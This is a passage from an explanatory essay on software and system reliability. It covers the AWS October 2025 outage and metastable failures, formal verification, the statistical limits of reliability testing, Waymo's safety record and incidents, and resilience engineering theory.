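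That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another Enactor applied a much newer one and began to delete obsolete plans. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was by then out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the clean-up then deleted. This left DynamoDB's address record empty, and programs could no longer connect to the database. Programmers call such a flaw a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. The automation could not repair the record, and engineers restored it by 2:25 am.

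EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover when DynamoDB did. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to keep the lease current. EC2 can start a new virtual machine only on a server with a current lease. Leases had been running out since 11:48 pm, and at 2:25 am the program began to renew them. There were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting the program's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

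This stage fits the definition of "metastable" well, although AWS does not use the word. The trigger had gone, repeated work kept the program overloaded, and shedding load and clearing the queues ended the collapse.

The later delays are less clear examples of a self-sustaining failure. A backlog of network settings for new virtual machines took until 10:36 am to clear, but a large backlog might take that long in any system. Meanwhile, health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which took working capacity out of service until engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36 am. That was also a feedback loop, but its trigger, the slow network settings, was still present.

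AWS promised to fix the race condition, test lease recovery at scale, and limit incoming work by queue length in the system that distributes network settings. The work on recovery may matter more than the race fix, because any other long interruption of DynamoDB could also have let the leases expire.

### Predicting the next one

In 2021, Bronson and colleagues considered it an open problem to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen before. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by AWS staff, describes tools for finding such failures in advance. An engineer writes a short description of a service's queues, timeouts and retries, but not of what the service does. A mathematical model then searches thousands of configurations for dangerous ones, taking seconds for each. A simulator checks the suspicious cases in minutes,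 and an emulator runs the most interesting ones for hours on real cloud machines. Finally, a stress test of the service itself confirms the results.

Their example is a service that can handle 10 requests a second but normally receives 5, with a timeout of five seconds. They simulated a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second. The service was still stuck half an hour after the surge when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35. A full queue of 35 takes three and a half seconds to process, which is within the timeout, but a full queue of 150 takes fifteen seconds, so the extra room that looks like a safety margin causes the failure.

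The emulator reproduced the failure, but the share of retries afterwards was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the team had not yet found out why. Isaacs and colleagues say that the models have little practical value to operators until a test on the real system confirms them. AWS was already using the tools on some of its services and aimed to rule out metastable failures in all of them.

Alvaro and colleagues' mathematical model tracks only how many requests are in the system and how many are waiting to be retried, and gives the probability of each next change. A system is metastable if it moves quickly into one of several groups of states, such as "queue nearly empty" or "queue full", but takes far longer to pass from one group to another. A simple queue without retries is never metastable. If the load is below capacity, even a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length.

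They also modelled two servers in a row. Even at a seemingly very safe load, less than a fifth of what the second server could handle, the model took about 10 million seconds, nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. They interpret this as a sign of metastability.

Both papers concentrate on retry storms. Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) wanted a more general test. In *Modeling Metastability*, they proved for a simple model of work flowing through a system that a metastable state requires a feedback cycle. Without a cycle, the output depends only on a limited stretch of recent input, so the effect of any shock must eventually disappear. A cycle alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue has one and is harmless.

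*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what makes a cycle dangerous. It gives each component a *potential*, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and that its own actions never increase. For a server, this could be the number of queued requests beyond what it can handle in one step, and for a client, the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. Each component is *stabilising*, meaning its potential falls to zero and stays there as long as its surroundings behave well.

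A *metastable fault* is a cycle of such components in which each can take an action that raises the next one's potential or fails to reduce it. In a retry storm, the client resends requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server then works through old copies, which does not shorten the client's list of unanswered requests. Both components are working as designed, but each keeps the other from recovering.

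Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure requires a metastable fault, provided that the components can stabilise together at all. The fault leads to a failure only if the order of events keeps favouring the harmful actions, so designers can tolerate the fault by changing that order. For example, a server can queue retries separately and serve new requests first. Clients can also wait longer after each failed attempt, which gives the server time to catch up.

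Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied the same idea to an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program was supposed to keep a minimum number of machines active. Some machines crashed, and the rest became so overloaded that they stopped sending the regular signals that showed they were running. The program put the machines that had stopped signalling to sleep and woke others to replace them. Sleep took effect at once but waking took time, so the remaining machines became even more overloaded and stopped signalling too. The number of active machines kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones had recovered. In the new design, the program delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake. Designing it did not require knowing why the machines had stopped signalling. The researchers prove that a simplified model of this design, not the platform's own code, stabilises after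 any temporary period of crashes.

### Whether a predicted failure is an ordinary defect

If a defect is a design flaw that somebody could find and remove, then a queue limit of 150 that traps a service is a defect, and changing that number repairs it. The cache failure can be removed too. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the web server exempt some of its database requests from timeouts. The answers to those requests will always reach the cache, which gradually refills and breaks the loop. These cases support Rushby's suspicion that emergent failures are mostly just unexpected. These failures are weakly emergent at most, since a simulation reveals them.

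Retry storms are harder to eliminate. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the underlying fault irremovable, because clients that retry and a server with limited capacity can always affect each other this way. Banning retries would prevent the storms, but every lost message would then become a failure for some user. Designers therefore keep the loop and make it harmless, which Avižienis and colleagues would call fault tolerance rather than fault removal. The operator of the 1,000-request server may also know that 600 is above the safe limit of 250 and still decide that more than doubling the capacity would cost too much. That is reasonable if the operator can shed load quickly, but somebody has to manage the known risk during operation.

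Prediction also depends on someone having modelled the right feedback loop. In one incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, the air conditioning failed and a machine's processor overheated. A temperature controller put the machine to sleep, but the program that distributes work classified it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Designers rarely include temperature in a model of their software. AWS described its prediction tools in May 2025, yet it had no recovery procedure for the collapse in its lease system that October.

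## How far defects can be removed, and what testing can show

The race condition that started the AWS outage of October 2025 was an ordinary defect that someone could have found beforehand by reading the address software closely enough. If engineers could find every such flaw before release, they would have much less to manage in operation. They come closest to finding them all when they can prove a program correct.

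### What a proof guarantees

A test shows how a program behaves on the inputs tested, while a formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by another program, that the program meets its specification on every input. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code meet the kernel's specification. The proof rules out whole classes of defects, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which testing cannot do. The work took roughly 20 person-years. The proof depended on the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the processor working correctly, though later work extended it to the compiled program.

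Writing a proof also forces engineers to state their assumptions. To prove that Ariane 5's alignment code could not overflow, someone would have had to write down a maximum horizontal velocity, which others could then have compared with the new rocket's trajectory.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three distributed systems whose developers had proved them correct. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. It found none in the proved protocols, where unverified systems often have bugs. Supporters of proof can fairly call this a success, although the proofs covered only part of the system that users depend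 on.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, had already given similar reasons for caution. A proof can contain a mistake, in which case it gives no estimate of how often the software will fail, and the specification may misstate what the engineers wanted. He also objected that proof could handle only programs of limited size and complexity. That objection has weakened, first with projects like seL4 and now because AI models can write proofs. A model's mistakes matter less here than elsewhere because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but it does not check whether the specification is right.

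### Why the last faults take longest to find

Most software has no proof of correctness. Its developers run it, wait for it to fail, and fix the fault responsible. Reliability improves quickly at first, then more slowly. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of total running time. After 130 failures, the average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds, while the total running time had risen nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 seconds.

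This happens because some faults cause trouble far more often than others. The frequent ones show up early, so developers remove them first. Those that remain take longer to appear, and removing each one makes less difference. Littlewood cites data on nine IBM products in which roughly a third of the faults were so rare that any one of them would appear about once in 5,000 years of use. Such faults can still matter in a widely used product, because 5,000 machines together accumulate 5,000 years of use every year, and the product may contain many of these faults.

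The slowdown affects developers who wait for failures to reveal faults. Someone reading the code might find a 5,000-year fault in an afternoon, because the fault is rare only because users seldom supply the input that triggers it. AI models make this kind of reading much easier, which is probably the best reason to expect more from fault removal now than Littlewood did in 2000. They also help attackers, who look for the triggering input on purpose, so fixing rare faults has become more urgent.

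A repair can also fail or introduce a new fault, though most statistical models of debugging assume perfect repairs. Littlewood points out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so a program's record before a fix is weak evidence about the program after it. A cautious assessor treats the repaired program as new and counts only its failure-free running since the last change.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has an unresolved case of this kind, although the defect is easy to describe. Some of its cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. The company said that it had updated the software in every affected car by November 2025. Most of the violations happened after the update, so a year later the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether it had worked (The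 Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

### Whether removal could ever be enough

To make a system safe purely by removing defects, engineers would need a complete specification covering every component, an environment that continues to match that specification, and a way to tell when no defects remain. Sceptics argue that engineers have none of these.

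Nobody can show that a specification is complete. Engineers could have flawlessly proved Ariane 5's faulty code correct if they had assumed Ariane 4's velocities. Defenders of defect removal reasonably reply that a missing requirement is a defect too, and that hazard analysis can look for it. Engineers may not need a complete specification, because a short list of things the system must never do, such as driving into a pedestrian it could have avoided, covers much of what matters for safety. But to write that list, people still have to imagine what could go wrong.

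Learned components make specification harder. Driverless cars recognise pedestrians using machine learning, in which developers train a program on many examples instead of writing rules. Nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so there is no full specification to prove the program against. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accept this but note that manufacturers also install simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional means and then need to prove less about the learned part. However, the car must still detect when to stop, which may be hard without learned perception.

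A system's surroundings also change after release. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Manufacturers can specify the conditions in which a system may operate and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold, much as Waymo did, but this works only if somebody notices the change in time.

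Testing can reveal defects but cannot show that none are left. A proof can show that the code it covers has no defects relative to its specification. For everything else, the usual argument is that a system with defects is still safe enough if it fails rarely enough, and that engineers can measure how often it fails.

With these replies, defenders of removal partly concede that removing defects before operation is not enough, since a backup subsystem and monitoring for changed conditions both act during operation. They concede less when they appeal to measurement, but that argument works only if testing can confirm failure rates as low as safety requires.

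### Ten billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical requirement for a life-critical system, a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. The requirement is then 10λ = 10⁻⁹, so λ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one failure in 10 billion hours.

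A single copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing once. Ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Even then, one failure would be very little evidence for estimating a rate.

Fixing bugs until the projected failure rate is low enough would also take too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time needed from published data on six programs. One of them, called A1, had a 0.98 chance of failing on a given input at the first recorded stage of debugging and a 0.00077 chance at the sixth. On a line fitted to the logarithms of these figures, the failure rate falls about fourfold with each bug removed. A system that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so to keep its chance of failing in that time to 10⁻⁹, its chance of failing on each input must be no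 more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. On the fitted line, A1 would reach this after 23 bugs had been removed. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, which would take 340,000 years to process. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a trend fitted to a few early bugs continues indefinitely, which favours the method.

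Testing takes much less time for systems that rarely have to act. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they need only about 16 days. The protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, for example, acts only on demand. Littlewood calculates that 4,600 failure-free demands give 99% confidence that such a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that 46,000 give the same confidence for once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so its testing cannot be shortened in this way.

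Butler and Finelli conclude that society must either accept lower reliability targets for such systems or give up confirming their reliability by experiment. The aviation industry's 1992 software guidelines recommended development practices instead of setting a failure rate. Littlewood found no evidence that good practice is enough to guarantee the reliability these systems need, though he acknowledged that recent airliners' service records had borne out the claims made before they flew. The arithmetic of testing limits what anyone can demonstrate in advance, but a system may be far more reliable than that.

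### Programs written separately

Another way to reach very low failure rates is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions and the program runs once a second. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² per execution, or roughly one in 100 million per hour. Modest testing of each version would then support a claim that the whole system has a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the hourly chance of a wrong vote could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

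In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If two versions with that failure rate failed independently, both would fail on the same input about once in two million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent failures would explain, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments later confirmed the result.

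One explanation is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes a subtler one, which is that some inputs are harder than others. This applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a one in ten chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. In fact, they fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times as often.

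The experiments all show that separate versions still bring some gain in reliability, but nobody can tell how much in a particular case without measuring how often the versions fail together, which requires as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

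### 275 million miles

Road vehicles have an easier target, because human drivers have fatal crashes far more often than flight computers fail. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher, and Zhao and colleagues repeat the calculation.

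The human rate, p, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths a mile. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives n = 3.0/p, which is 275 million miles. The same rule covers the earlier cases, and for 99% confidence the 3.0 becomes 4.6.

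| Claim | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| At most one failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| At most one failure in 10 billion hours | 30 billion hours | 46 billion hours |
| At most 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 422 million miles |

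By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the distance a fleet must drive to about 435 million miles for 95% confidence. Showing that driverless cars are ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the software does not change. Companies have sometimes pointed instead to a falling number of disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to measure safety this way. Doing so gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers whether or not the car becomes safer, and drivers who trust the software more may fail to take over when they should.

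### Starting from earlier evidence

The 275 million figure is calculated without using anything the engineers learned before the road test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. This normally requires a probability for every possible rate, which is far more detail than anyone can justify. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the detail the assessor had to invent.

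*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal could, at worst, believe there is a 90% chance that it only just does and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is good enough are then 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must be 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply them by about 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the design goal, a hundredth of p. This reaches 2.1 at 69 million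 miles, a quarter of the classical figure.

An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9. These must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. In this example, the method saves mileage only if the assessor already thinks the car is about as likely as not to meet the design goal. The method also cannot support a claim that the car is better than that goal, however long the test.

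Most of the effort therefore goes into justifying the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified to the same standard, later turned out to be free of safety faults. This is reasonable for a simple emergency-stop system with many predecessors, but much harder to defend for a new kind of car, where the claim, made before the car has driven on a public road, is that it is probably 100 times safer than a human driver. The paper also extends the method to changes of software or location, but the assessor must then justify a belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

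Under the 2019 paper's formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to nearly 1.6 billion. This is because the worst-case assessor can suppose that a car meeting the goal would be almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

Doubts about whether test results are independent can weaken the evidence from testing even more. Failures often cluster, for instance during a storm, so a long run without failures may only mean that conditions have been easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, added this possibility to the method. They found that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, a growing run of successes eventually lowers confidence in the system, because easy conditions become the more plausible explanation.

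Even a method designed to be cautious can mislead if the records omit relevant details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly or miss a danger, but a crude log records only that it failed. The missing detail has no effect if there are no failures. But suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of mistake it was needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, while one who does know needs about 10 trillion.

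An assessor with better records needs more evidence, because one who knows that the monitor missed a danger can suspect that good monitors almost never do so. This one mistake then counts heavily against the monitor. The crude log hides the grounds for that suspicion, so a result based on it looks cautious but is too optimistic. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor *never* makes one of the two mistakes, no finite number of successes restores confidence. Salako and Muhammad propose working out the result for every possible combination of mistakes and using the worst. Their figures are illustrative and do not translate into miles.

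### The driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its published safety data. This is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but it does not settle the comparison on deaths, because the record includes a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance is 435 million miles by the classical method and far more by the conservative Bayesian one. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a comparison on deaths alone.

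Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The reduction varies by type of crash, from 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections to only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

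The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison from federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers judged case by case which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. These reductions are smaller than those Waymo reports, partly because they include crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the institute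 found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's figure.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, also compared Waymo's cars with recent cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent cars and 92% fewer than all cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, though Waymo's involvement means the study was not independent.

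Waymo's crash record combines the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, only the miles since the last software change would count. Waymo answers that it uses separate tests and a safety case to approve a release, not the crash data. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the safety of the next release.

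Averages can also hide particular defects. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that company dashboards can give too little weight to rare situations and minor incidents, Infobae reports. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate an average for other companies. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

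## Resilience engineering: its concepts, its theory and its evidence

Resilience engineering studies how organisations, and the machines they run, cope when events go beyond what anyone planned for, whereas a fleet's crash rate mostly reflects ordinary days. The field grew partly out of NASA's troubles around 2000. Three space exploration missions failed in 1999, when the agency was under pressure to work "faster, better, cheaper", and the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. In a set of slides, *Resilience is a Verb*, David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, attributes these losses to systems that became more brittle under that pressure, meaning more likely to collapse suddenly when pushed past their limits. Safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, in 2004 to discuss such problems, and in 2006 Woods, Erik Hollnagel and Nancy Leveson edited the field's first book,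 *Resilience Engineering*.

### Four meanings of resilience

People use "resilience" to mean several different things, and *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts the technical uses into four groups.

- *Rebound* is the return to normal after a shock. An analyst would measure how long it takes for journey times to get back to their usual level.
- *Robustness* is the ability to absorb disturbances that the designers modelled. The cars detect the barriers and plan another route, as Waymo says its cars do.
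- *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when a surprise goes past those limits. Suppose the cars misread the barriers and thirty of them end up nose to tail in a side street. Staff stop sending cars there, borrow drivers from the depot, ask the police which streets are open, and cancel some trips so that others can continue.
- *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to go on adapting for years. As the company enters new cities and its fleet grows, it keeps changing its maps, its staffing and its arrangements with the road authorities.

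Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 after surprises of this kind. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. The company restricted freeway driving while it improved how the cars noticed and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the notice, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo suspended freeway service the next day but continued to operate on surface streets, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* It then recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. No injuries were reported.

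Waymo attempted robustness by improving how its cars handled closures, but the next surprise took a different form. Giving up freeway trips to protect people was closer to graceful extensibility, because it changed the fleet's priorities. A committee of Waymo employees made that decision, which the cars could not have made themselves.

### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods later developed the third meaning into a theory that assumes resources are always finite and change never stops. Finite resources limit the range of situations that any person, team, machine or organisation can handle, and because the world keeps changing, some events will fall outside that range. Woods calls these events "model surprise" in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*. They are difficult not only because they are rare but also because they contradict the picture of the world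 on which people based their plans.

The theory's central quantity is *capacity for manoeuvre*, what a unit has left to respond with after meeting its current demands. *Saturation* occurs when nothing is left. Suppose a fleet of 800 robotaxis has 20 remote assistants, who can each answer one question a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving. The whole fleet then asks eight questions a minute, so the assistants could handle twelve more.

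Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each car starts sending a question once every 20 minutes. The assistants receive 40 questions a minute and can answer 20. After ten minutes, about 160 cars are standing still. A waiting car sends no new questions, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are stuck in the road and the 400 still moving send only 20 questions a minute. Each stuck car then waits about 20 minutes for an answer. The company could have called in more assistants, let the cars cross without contacting an assistant, or taken cars off the road, but it had to start within minutes, and last year's average response time would have given it no warning.

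Woods sets out ten *proto-theorems*. The first three concern a single unit. Its capacity has limits and some events will exceed them, so it needs a way to extend its capacity as it approaches saturation. The next three concern networks of units. No unit can have enough range to manage the risk of saturation alone, so it depends on neighbours that notice its difficulty and lend it capacity. Neighbours can also make things worse, because each has its own goals and puts pressure on the others.

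The last four describe why this is hard. Performing well in normal conditions and stretching near the limit are separate abilities, and investing in one can weaken the other. Each unit sees the situation only from its own position in the network, and no position is best. Units also usually misjudge their own capacity, so they have to keep correcting their estimates.

Proto-theorems are not proven theorems. Woods draws them from the two assumptions and from patterns in case studies, and calls for further testing. Some are close to being true by definition, such as the claim that finite resources mean limited capacity. Others do not follow from the assumptions alone. For example, change can continue for decades without exceeding what a lift's controller can handle, so the assumptions do not show that every system will soon meet a surprise it cannot manage. The claim about networks is also limited,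 because a network's resources are finite too, and neighbours can help only if the same event has not overwhelmed them.

The theory gives no rates or sizes, so, like Perrow's theory of normal accidents, it is hard to refute. It is more useful as a source of questions for an operator, such as how much spare capacity remains at the busiest hour and who would notice it running out.

### Three ways to break down

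Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three patterns of failure, using examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

*Decompensation* happens when a system runs out of responses as disturbances build up. The system compensates at first, which can hide how serious the trouble is, and then suddenly can no longer do so. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

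*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed with the state regulator, reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes between noon and 11 pm. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

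The overload also reached the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The dispatchers were Waymo's neighbours in Woods's sense, but they had little spare capacity to help because they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. To prevent decompensation, Woods recommends anticipating the bottleneck and acting before reaching it. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, more than three and a half hours after firefighters were sent to the substation.

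Groups work at *cross-purposes* when each does what is sensible for itself but makes things harder for the whole. Stephens, Woods and colleagues studied this in a hospital in *Colliding Dilemmas*. When a ward is nearly full, for example, its staff may delay taking patients from the emergency department to keep a bed free for somebody sicker. The emergency department then has to keep looking after those patients and has less room for new arrivals. Each unit protects its own reserve by using up another's. Machines can also work at cross-purposes, as when some robotaxis blocked others during the blackout. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. The remedy is coordination across groups and levels.

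*Getting stuck in outdated approaches* means relying on what worked before after conditions have changed. Woods's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam struck its wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come off on earlier flights that landed safely, and managers under pressure to keep to the schedule discounted the evidence that this strike was dangerous. The remedy is to look for signs that a plan no longer fits the conditions, and revise it before an accident.

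The blackout also fits this pattern. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages. There had also been a warning about the hotline in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

One event fits all three patterns, which suggests that they are different views of a failure rather than separate kinds of failure. The patterns can help investigators look beyond a broken part, but an investigator who already knows the outcome can probably find at least one of them in any large failure.

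### Hollnagel's four potentials

Hollnagel defines resilience by what an organisation must be able to do. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) describes a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it continues to perform as required. This definition is wider than Woods's graceful extensibility because it includes expected disturbances.

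Herrera's *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience* describes the four abilities, which Hollnagel now calls potentials. An organisation must *respond* to what is happening, *monitor* for signs of what may happen soon, *learn* from experience (including what went well), and *anticipate* threats and opportunities further ahead.

Responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning are easier to tell apart in a real case. In May 2026, an empty Waymo car in Atlanta drove into a flooded road and stood there for about an hour. Quartz's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta service* (2026) reports that the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, and that Waymo uses such warnings, among other signals, to prepare its fleet. Waymo responded by recovering the car and pausing its Atlanta service. Its monitoring depended partly on a signal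 that came too late. Better anticipation would have meant asking, before the storm season, what the cars would do if roads flooded before a warning was issued. The company had already begun to learn about the danger, having recalled its cars two weeks earlier because they might not stop for floodwater on faster roads.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel distinguishes two definitions of safety. Under *Safety-I*, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, so practitioners study accidents to find causes, then remove them or put up barriers. Under *Safety-II*, it means that as many things as possible go right. On this view, plans never fully match the work, and operations usually succeed because people adjust their work to the circumstances. Such adjustments occasionally contribute to accidents. Investigators who see them only in accidents will conclude that people should stop adjusting,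 and may remove what normally keeps the system safe.

If an airport handles 200,000 landings a year and two go wrong, a manager who studies only the failures has two cases to learn from and ignores the other 199,998. Herrera argues that nobody can base everyday management on events that hardly ever happen.

But ordinary successes can also teach the wrong lesson. Shuttle flights that shed foam and landed safely helped convince managers that foam was harmless. Learning from a success requires asking how close it came to failure, which is a Safety-I question. Woods warns that studying how people adapt does not mean approving of what they do, since a local workaround may bring the system closer to a danger they cannot see. The contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II also depends on whether engineers ever practised Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it, and Leveson denies that they did.

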